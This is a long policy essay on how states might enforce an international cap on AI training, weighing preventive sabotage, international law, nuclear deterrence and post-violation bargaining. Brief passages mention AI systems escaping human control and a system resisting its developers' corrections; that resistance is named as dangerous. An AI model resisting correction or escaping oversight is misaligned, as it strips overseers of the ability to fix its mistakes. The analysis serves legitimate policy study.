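MIRI's draft treaty includes the threat of force. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the violator intended.

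When one party suspects another of running a covert project, it can demand an explanation. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to clarify. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the order. But an Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If either is the suspect, it can veto the inspection, a finding that it has broken the treaty, and any penalty.

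The provision for "Protective Actions" has no such veto. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, any party may act on its own to stop them. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, though it may skip them in an emergency. Permitted measures include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker may not use them to take territory or change a government, and must publicly state its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. A state that withdraws from the treaty must give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that it can still be attacked if it resumes development.

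All parties also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets these conditions. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a government that had already broken the cap would be unlikely to keep that promise while missiles were hitting its data centres.

The draft also deals poorly with cheating that has already succeeded. A Protective Action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activities have ceased, so a violator that closed its hidden site could claim to meet that condition while keeping the model weights. Scher and colleagues admit that their controls focus on training, and that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would need more invasive controls over its use. They also say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves,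 but they don't explain how leaders should make that choice.

### What international law permits

Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, a reading that most international lawyers would probably reject. Article 2(4) bars states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack lands, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might take years to develop. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

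The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace even if nobody has attacked. But the United States and China are both permanent members, and either could veto a resolution against itself.

Announcing the policy in advance does not solve the legal problem either. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. If a state used MAIM to extract an agreement on inspections, its rival might therefore later disown the agreement as coerced. The legality of the lower steps of the ladder is less clear, because lawyers disagree about when cyber sabotage amounts to a use of force.

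Lawyers dispute whether a state can validly consent in advance, by signing a treaty, to being attacked for violating it, and whether it can later withdraw that consent. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. MIRI's draft would also permit attacks on states that never signed it and so have not consented.

The law is much clearer about what the discovering state may do short of force. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach is a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose, and secret training far above the cap would qualify. The other party to a two-state treaty may then suspend or terminate it. It may also be entitled to take countermeasures that don't involve force, such as withholding trade benefits it owes the violator. The breach therefore frees the discovering state to train above the cap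 too, but late discovery has made that remedy inadequate.

In practice, all this matters politically, though it would not physically prevent an attack. An attacker with no legal case would find it harder to win allies, secure bases, or keep sanctions in place, and the violator could present itself as the victim.

### Whether the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, assessed MAIM soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* has since collected arguments on both sides, drawing on critics at RAND, MIRI and his own think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

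Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees about a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months or more, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. These are one analyst's estimates, and he treats the claims as largely independent. A treaty might raise the first figure, but even at 90% the total would be only 32%, so most of the doubt is about whether governments would act and whether their rivals would back down.

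One objection is that AI development has no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a state can gradually enlarge its data centres and training runs without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. Delaney replies that an uncertain threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A rival can also show where its limits are by starting with small responses.

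The cap in the hypothetical treaty answers much of this objection, since eighteen months of training far above it is clearly a violation. But the cap doesn't settle how to respond to a breach. If the threatened penalty for every breach is an attack, a government will hesitate to carry it out over a minor breach, and its rival may conclude that it would also hesitate over a major one. If the penalty depends on how serious the breach is, the two sides can argue about its seriousness while the violator keeps working.

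Hardening a site makes it more difficult to damage, but is slow and conspicuous. Delaney accepts that underground or dispersed training might survive an attack, but answers that computing power is now highly concentrated, so a state that tried to protect it would lose time and money. That answer doesn't cover a site that nobody has found, and a threat to attack forbidden data centres may even encourage a state to hide them better. In a formal model, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that threats of preventive war deter best when a rival can observe the programme.

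A further problem is that data centres must stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor projects and, if necessary, disable them without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and other thieves. Governments would have to leave a project open to sabotage by a hostile intelligence service while closing it to everyone else, and doing both well seems hard.

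The danger of escalation counts against carrying out the threat as well as making it. AI data centres support civilian businesses and may support armed forces, so an attack meant to slow one training run could look like an attempt to cripple the country. The target may have promised to retaliate, for the same reason its rival promised to attack. Supporters of MAIM reply that a known escalation ladder and remotely located data centres would keep a conflict limited. Their preference for covert sabotage fits poorly with that argument. If the target mistakes sabotage for an accident, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve. If it recognises the sabotage but can't tell who did it, it may retaliate against the wrong state.

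Two of the three people who wrote the RAND commentary have since explored other approaches. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help a state worried about late discovery even if the violator ignored every warning.

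The hardest objection to answer is that the violator may be too strong to punish by the time anyone catches it. In Fearon's model, the discovering state has no reason to fight once the violator's power has stopped growing, and a prior threat doesn't change that unless backing down would itself hurt the discovering state. A violator can foresee this before it starts, which gives it a reason to hide its programme until its lead is complete, because the threat is most believable while there is still growth to prevent.

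Delaney answers doubts about credibility by proposing to escalate gradually, so that each step makes the next more believable. That could work against a project discovered early, but after a late discovery the violator would keep advancing during the escalation.

Another answer is to make the punishment depend less on a later decision to fight. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside declared chip clusters that would let either state permanently disable the other's, and new chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. Disabling a declared cluster could punish a violator but would not affect a hidden one. Licensing would eventually shut down newer chips in a hidden data centre, but not older chips or any made in secret. These devices would also give each state a way to cripple an honest rival, and Scher and colleagues leave them out of their draft.

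A government can make it harder to back down from a threat of force by staking its reputation on the threat, for example by writing it into law or repeating it to allies. If the threat fails to deter cheating, the government must either start a war it would otherwise have avoided or show those allies that it didn't mean what it said.

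## The case for accepting the new balance

Acquiescence means accepting the changed balance of power without using force to reverse it. A government that acquiesces after its threats have failed loses face, but may still be making the right choice if the country can live with the violator's lead. Some of the best arguments for acquiescence come from Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why a declining state might rationally fight. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. AGI usually means AI that does a broad range of tasks at least as well as people, but Fearon uses the term for everything from current models to superintelligence.

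### Why a lead in AI may not defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI might undermine it. A state could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back.

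To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at about the same time. Fearon points out that thousands of steps would have to go right and that nobody could rehearse them against the real target. He doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success.

Suppose the discovering state has 300 launchers and the violator has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, three launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the violator would need a success rate of about 99.965% against each. In practice, one faulty sensor or program could make many of the attacks fail at once, and the violator might learn of the fault only after it had started the war.

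Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces, but the defender can jam the sensors or broadcast recorded submarine sounds from another location. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous for the attacker.

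AI would probably help more against mobile launchers, because it could search satellite images far faster than people can and greatly reduce the area to attack. The defender can respond by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving the launchers faster. None of these measures requires advanced AI, so a state that has just fallen eighteen months behind could still use them.

Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable. Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, so that an AI can't predict the choice before the order goes out. A state could choose its launchers' hiding places the same way. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

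Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist also thinks AI could improve deception more than detection and so act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

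Command networks may be a more promising target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is most likely to matter here, through cyberattacks, though they find the effect hard to assess. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

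A near-perfect missile defence would be harder still. Long-range missiles fly at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in less than half an hour, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. If a violator did build a perfect shield, Fearon expects its rivals to get around it, perhaps by smuggling in small nuclear devices as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

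Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders or generals. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, since people could not safely trust even their own government with the results. A state that discovers cheating needs a more specific fear before it starts a war.

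These doubts also apply to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to gain such an advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to achieve this.

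### Contests of strength and contests of nerve

Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins even if it cares less about the result. Nuclear weapons turn these wars into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares becomes at least as important as its strength.

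Winter-Levy's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and he estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has had no noticeable success in coercing it to stop developing them.

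Suppose each state in this auction would lose 100 units in a nuclear exchange. A state that would lose 60 units by giving in should accept up to a 60% risk of war rather than concede, while a rival that would gain only 10 units should accept no more than 10%. If the violator tried to overthrow the discovering state's government, the discovering state would have far more to lose by giving in than the violator would have to gain. Better AI would not change that unless it could disarm the discovering state.

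But the contest over which state will accept more risk also counts against an attack by the discovering state. If it bombs data centres in the violator's territory, the violator is defending its homeland and perhaps its government's survival, so it may accept more risk than the attacker.

Whether an attack is worth that risk depends on how bad acquiescence would be. Suppose the discovering state would lose 20% of everything it values if it accepted the violator's lead. If an attack led to a nuclear exchange, the state would lose everything. Otherwise, the attack would have an even chance of preventing the 20% loss. Attacking is then better than acquiescing only if the risk of a nuclear exchange is below about 11%, even if the attack does no other harm. If leaders think acquiescence would mean losing 80% of what they value, that threshold rises to about 67%. Attacking would look somewhat better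 if these figures included the possibility that acquiescence leads to a nuclear crisis later.

### What acquiescence gives up

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its other interests. Fearon expects that an early lead in AI could help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It could also help against countries without nuclear weapons, including allies of the state that discovered the cheating. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI-improved targeting disables American forces at the start. If the state that discovered the cheating accepts the violator's lead, it may struggle to keep its promises to defend such places.

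Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. That is less reassuring while only the violator has the best models. Cyberwarfare may also discourage attacks if both states can penetrate each other's military systems, because neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. But if only the violator can find and fix its own weaknesses while disabling its rival's communications, it could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time.

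The economic loss could be larger than the territorial one. If AI lets the violator's economy grow by 10% a year while the discovering state's grows by 3%, the violator's economy will nearly double relative to the other in ten years. The discovering state would still be safe from invasion, but it would lose influence over trade, technical standards and countries that depend on the violator's products. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists economic growth and control of the global information environment among the ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China.

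CNAS also includes large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend or that people can no longer stop. Nuclear deterrence does not protect against this risk, and accepting the new balance lets the violator continue the training that the cap was meant to prevent. Fearon worries less about conquest than about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If the state that discovered the violation let the violator keep developing such models, it would be relying on the competence of a government it had just caught cheating.

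Keeping the nuclear deterrent secure would also be expensive and dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that launchers driven faster are more likely to have accidents, and that a government afraid of cyberattacks may give junior officers the authority to launch. The violator could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

Some of these losses might not be permanent. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes be unworkable. RAND (2026) distinguishes the race to develop AGI from the races to gain military power from it and to adopt it across the economy. It also says that accidents, misuse and social disruption will reduce AGI's benefits. A violator that rushed its models into use might therefore lose part of its lead.

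Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection that includes Fearon's, suggests that China might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and try to make better use of them. China might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Attacking the leader would then be counterproductive, because the follower wants the leader to keep producing things worth stealing. CNAS likewise advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

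A state that accepts the new balance can also prepare militarily. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the AI race, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend using AI to support deception, resistance to cyberattack and large numbers of weapons. A state that lags in AI could pursue much of this with older models.

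### The violator may be the one that attacks

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined how likely states are to go to war over AGI. They later revised the analysis as a RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, the analysis covers four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

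The discovery of a hidden programme would give other states more reason to attack. The violator's power is growing, perhaps quickly, and a government that broke a treaty looks more likely to make harsh demands later. But the violator's nuclear weapons make an attack extremely dangerous, and the attack might fail because the violator can copy its models to other sites.

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which states might resort to preventive force and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Both findings are judgements about hypothetical cases, and other analysts disagree. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of estimates of the danger and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

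The second finding is a problem for the discovering state, because the violator is closest to a monopoly. Mueller also notes that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. Such a state could use its best models in the attack, and it could lose its lead by waiting.

Fearon's 1995 model gives a sense of how strong this motive could be. Suppose the violator has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but expects the discovering state to catch up and cut that to 50% in the next period. With the future weighted as before (δ = 0.9), war is rational for the violator if it costs less than 70% of the stake. In the cases set out earlier, war was never rational for the discovering state if it cost more than 35%. Nuclear retaliation could easily cost more than 70%, so the calculation doesn't predict a full-scale war, but it suggests that the violator may be more tempted to attack than the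 discovering state.

A discovering state that decides against force therefore can't assume the danger has passed. If it abandons the cap and rushes to catch up, the violator becomes the declining power and may try to sabotage the discovering state's data centres or chip factories. Standby capacity would help the discovering state recover, but would also make it a more urgent target. If it doesn't try to catch up, the violator has less reason to attack but keeps its lead for longer.

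Nuclear threats would do little to prevent covert sabotage. Mueller thinks that states could mount some limited or ambiguous attacks with little risk of a nuclear response, and that victims may be unable to prove who was responsible. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less effective. A government cannot fully follow both this recommendation and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want data centres to stay vulnerable so that threats of sabotage can deter.

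### When retaliatory forces might fail

The case for accepting the new balance is much weaker if the violator's AI improves faster than the discovering state can protect its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast a threatened state adapts. If the military advantage comes faster, the threatened state is vulnerable for a time, even if its countermeasures would eventually work.

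Late discovery makes such a window more likely. Suppose the violator can find and target most of the discovering state's launchers 30 months after starting its hidden programme, and the discovering state needs 24 months to disperse them and build decoys. If the discovering state learns of the programme after two months, it finishes four months before the violator can target its launchers. If it learns after eighteen months, its launchers are exposed for a year.

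A rival may not know that the window has opened. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a missile shield would take the violator several years of visible construction. But if the violator used better AI to analyse intelligence it already collected, its rivals might see no change.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises a different concern, predicting that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A leading state might then build enough equipment to realistically attack enemy nuclear forces, while weaker states struggled to build countermeasures in time. Fearon would presumably answer that cheaper hardware doesn't make thousands of untested steps more reliable, and that even a large force of machines must find its targets. But a state with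 far more sensors and missiles could tolerate more failures.

The Cold War offers some reassurance. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Yet by Winter-Levy's account, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent. The United States also refrained from a nuclear attack while it alone had the bomb, in part because its leaders doubted the public would tolerate one. Even if AI advanced overnight, armed forces would need much longer to test it and rehearse an attack.

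A first strike can matter without destroying every weapon, though. Most academic theorists of nuclear deterrence hold that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long been based on the view that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the violator's leaders think the same way, they may make bolder demands long before they can disarm the discovering state completely. Assessments of submarines and sensors can't determine how much damage those leaders would accept, because that is a political judgment.

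### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may act on a different view. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He cites Japan, which he says started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

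Burdette and Demelash find the risk of preventive attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Clark observes that telling policymakers how powerful AI is may therefore make war more likely. The discovering state signed a cap, so its leaders probably hold some of these beliefs already. To persuade them to accept the new balance, Fearon's supporters would have to argue that AI can be dangerous enough to limit and still be unable to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Both can be true, but a government that has just learned it was deceived would be hard to convince.

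Some leaders may accept all of Fearon's reasoning about nuclear war and still prefer to risk one. Patell and Guest suggest that a government might accept the risk of escalation to avoid a threat to its country's existence. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that mutual assured destruction no longer deters when losing the AGI race means losing sovereignty. It mainly concludes that states will keep racing despite the danger, and it assumes that the winner takes everything, which Fearon disputes. Winter-Levy thinks leaders may instead fear nuclear war more, because they know what it looks like but can only guess what life under a rival's AI lead would be like.

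The discovering state's willingness to risk nuclear war rather than submit also makes it hard to subjugate. If the violator knows that its rival would rather use nuclear weapons than lose its independence, it has good reason not to threaten that independence. The discovering state can therefore keep its weapons ready and wait to see what the violator demands instead of attacking first. It loses that option if it is about to lose the ability to retaliate, and its leaders may wrongly believe that it is.

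## The case for a new bargain after discovery

If the discovering state waits to see what the violator demands, its bargaining power may shrink. It could instead make its own demands while the violator still has something to lose from a war. Compensation for the shift in power that has already happened may be fair, but in Fearon's model the shift still to come is what makes war rational. This suggests that the most useful concessions are those that keep the violator from pulling further ahead.

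A new bargain need not stop the violator's gains entirely. In the model, the discovering state never prefers war, however small its losses from fighting, if the violator's future chance of winning is no higher than its present chance divided by the discount factor δ. If the violator has a 60% chance at discovery and δ is 0.9, that limit is about 67%. A bargain that held the violator there, instead of letting it reach 80%, would remove the case for war, provided the violator also made large concessions immediately. If the discovering state is more patient, with δ at 0.99, the limit falls to about 61%, and the violator would have to give up almost all further gains. In neither case would the violator have to return to the even balance the two states had when they signed the treaty.

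### Why the violator might agree

A violator that expects to be much stronger soon has a reason to refuse a new bargain. Suppose it now has a 60% chance of winning a war, each side would lose the equivalent of 40% of the stake by fighting, and bargains roughly follow the odds of winning. If the discovering state attacks now, the violator can expect 60 − 40 = 20% of the stake. If nobody attacks before its chance of winning reaches 80%, it can expect 80%. It should therefore accept a freeze that leaves it with 60% only if it thinks the chance of an attack is at least one in three, and an even split only if it thinks that chance is at least one in two.

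At that cost, a discovering state that followed Fearon's reasoning would not attack, because war made sense in this case only at a cost below 30%. But the violator can't be sure how much its rival values the stake, which gives the discovering state some leverage. Control over trade or chips may give it more leverage.

The two governments may also fear the same accident. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theoretic model of the AI race to include misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes another model, in which a state is partly deterred from cheating if it expects to suffer from a catastrophe that its cheating causes. Only detection can deter a state that cheats purely to get ahead. The violator knew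 the dangers when it signed the cap, and it trained above the cap anyway. It may be more willing to stop now that it has a lead, but the discovering state would be unwise to count on that.

### What the violator could offer

Full rollback would help most, if it were possible. If the violator lost its hidden chips, its models and everything its researchers had learned, both the completed and the remaining shift in power would disappear. Chips are the easiest part, because inspectors can count them and watch workers destroy them, and the violator would need time to replace them. Proving that no copy of a model survives is far harder, and researchers can't unlearn a method. Partial rollback would therefore leave much of the completed shift in place, but it would slow further progress, which is still very valuable on Fearon's argument.

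The violator could instead share the weights of the model it trained. This is the only offer it can't take back, because the discovering state would keep its copy. The discovering state also wouldn't have to repeat a dangerous training run. But the violator might hand over a weaker model or one with hidden flaws, and it would keep the staff and data centres that could build a new model. Two governments would then hold models that both had once considered too dangerous to train, so theft or an accident could happen in two places instead of one.

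Sharing everything at once could also give the violator a reason to fight. It would become the declining power, as its chance of winning fell from 60% to 50%. If the discovering state then drove the hardest bargain it could, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the violator would do better to attack first in any war that cost it less than half the stake. Sharing could instead happen in three stages, raising the discovering state's chance of winning from 40% to 44%, then to 48% and finally to 50%. Concessions can offset each of these smaller shifts, so the violator never prefers war.

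Intrusive monitoring could catch a second violation while the gain from it was still small, though it wouldn't reduce the lead the violator already has. It also carries risks for the violator. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and deployment patterns, which could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses. The discovering state might want those secrets to catch up, so the violator would have good reason to suspect its inspectors.

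Monitoring also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. In RAND's analysis, a state that can't see into its own AI industry can't prove that it is complying. Restraint is feasible only if the side that finds transparency more burdensome can accept it, so the other side may gain by paying for monitoring equipment or technical help. But detection becomes less useful as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish cheating.

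The effect of compensation depends on its form. A single payment could make up for markets the discovering state has already lost but would not slow the violator. A transfer of advanced chips would help the discovering state catch up and so reduce the expected shift in power. A permanent share of the income from the hidden models would be worth more than either if the violator kept paying, but the violator could stop once it was strong enough to refuse.

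Limits on use are the weakest offer. The violator might promise never to aim its models at the discovering state's nuclear command network, or to use them only for medicine and science. But it would still have the models, and the next generation would be better. The discovering state would have to decide whether to believe that the violator will use its new power as promised.

### Why a promise from the violator is hard to believe

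Patell and Guest study how a state with a decisive strategic advantage could reassure its rivals. They think the United States could acquire powerful AI well before its adversaries, and they ask how it could show that it would not "trample" them, meaning use its advantage to threaten their survival. They don't discuss a state that has broken a treaty. Applying their analysis to the violator extends it to a harder case, because the United States in their account has not yet gained its advantage and has broken no cap.

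They identify two problems that even an honest leader faces. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may matter little once AI has made it far richer and stronger. If the violator deposits assets worth 5% of its economy and the economy then triples, the deposit is worth less than 2% of the economy. The type shift problem is that the government's intentions may change. New leaders may be more aggressive, or the same leaders may become so once domination is within reach. Nobody has held such power before, so a rival has no record from which to judge how those leaders would use it.

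Patell and Guest give a simple condition for the type shift problem. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage, *c* the cost of a preventive war to the threatened state, and *V*<sub>B</sub> what that state would lose if the leader trampled it. The threatened state holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

If the threatened state would lose 30 units from war and 100 from subjugation, it tolerates up to a 30% chance of betrayal before choosing war. This calculation assumes that a preventive war always removes the threat, which overstates the case for war. If war would succeed only half the time, and a failed war left the threat unchanged, the state would tolerate up to a 60% chance of betrayal.

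A state caught cheating is closer to that limit from the start. The discovering state may have thought it 20% likely that its partner would exploit a decisive advantage. If an aggressive government is four times as likely to cheat as a restrained one, the discovery raises that estimate to 50%. The estimate shouldn't reach 100%, because the violator might have cheated out of a mistaken fear that its partner was cheating too. But Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions. A few months of good behaviour would do little to lower the estimate.

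### Four ways to pay for credibility

A leader can try to make its promises more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest divide these costly signals into four kinds, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

A government ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. It might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish it for breaking the vow. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish their leaders for betraying an adversary if the country gained by it. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. The violator has also already damaged the reputation it would be putting at risk.

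Sunk costs, which a state incurs at once whatever it does later, also do little to show that a violator is restrained. Suppose a violator would lose 30 units in a preventive war and gain 50 from domination. A restrained violator would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 80, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate later. An aggressive violator would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept.

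Installment costs fall due in the future and, like sunk costs, must be paid whatever the state does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a military base abroad. If the violator agreed to fund a joint inspectorate every year, the payments would prove no more about its intentions than a sunk cost would, though the inspectors might still be useful.

The most promising kind is the reducible cost, which a state pays at the start and recovers if it complies. The violator could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the violator broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, because the owner can go on using them remotely while they sit in another country. The deposit can therefore last indefinitely, whereas a violator that deposited money could wait for repayment and then attack. The violator might also seize the chips by force, but if the host destroyed them at the first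 sign of aggression, the violator would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

This classification deals with what a cost reveals or how it changes incentives. Patell and Guest deliberately leave out measures that would prevent a decisive advantage from arising, so their strategy excludes some of the violator's best options. Demolishing the hidden data centre is a sunk cost, and an aggressive violator with copies of its models might accept it willingly, but the demolition would still slow its next training run. The discovering state should therefore care more about how a concession affects the violator's capabilities than about how much it hurts.

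### Making domination impossible

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make a state unable to trample others even if it wanted to. The state could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or that refuse dangerous requests from their own operators. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear that state.

The rival would find it hard to be sure that the violator's AI systems are safe. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse dangerous requests reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that produces refusals. The rival would have to verify that every system it knows about is safe and that no others exist. The discovery has just shown that the violator's earlier declarations about which systems it had were false. A safe system might also invent weapons technology while doing ordinary research, or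 help build an unsafe successor. To prevent the latter, each generation would have to refuse such work. A system that resisted change in this way could be dangerous, because its developers might be unable to correct its mistakes.

A narrower guarantee could apply to weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A missile could also disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which is simpler because it only has to detect its own location. Either restriction would reassure a rival only if it covered most of the arsenal and the owner couldn't remove it or build unrestricted replacements. A violator could offer this kind of guarantee more easily than a promise about its models, since missiles are easier to count than files, but it wouldn't prevent cyberattacks or economic pressure.

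Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to make credible if rivals are confident that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. It becomes easier if they doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get it, or that the leader would use it against them. Suppose the discovering state puts the probabilities of these three conditions at 50%, 90% and 80%. The combined chance of subjugation is then 36%, above the 30% limit in the earlier example. Concessions that cut the last probability to 60% would lower the combined chance to 27%. If the discovering state were certain of the first two conditions, the same concessions would leave the risk at 60%, twice the limit.

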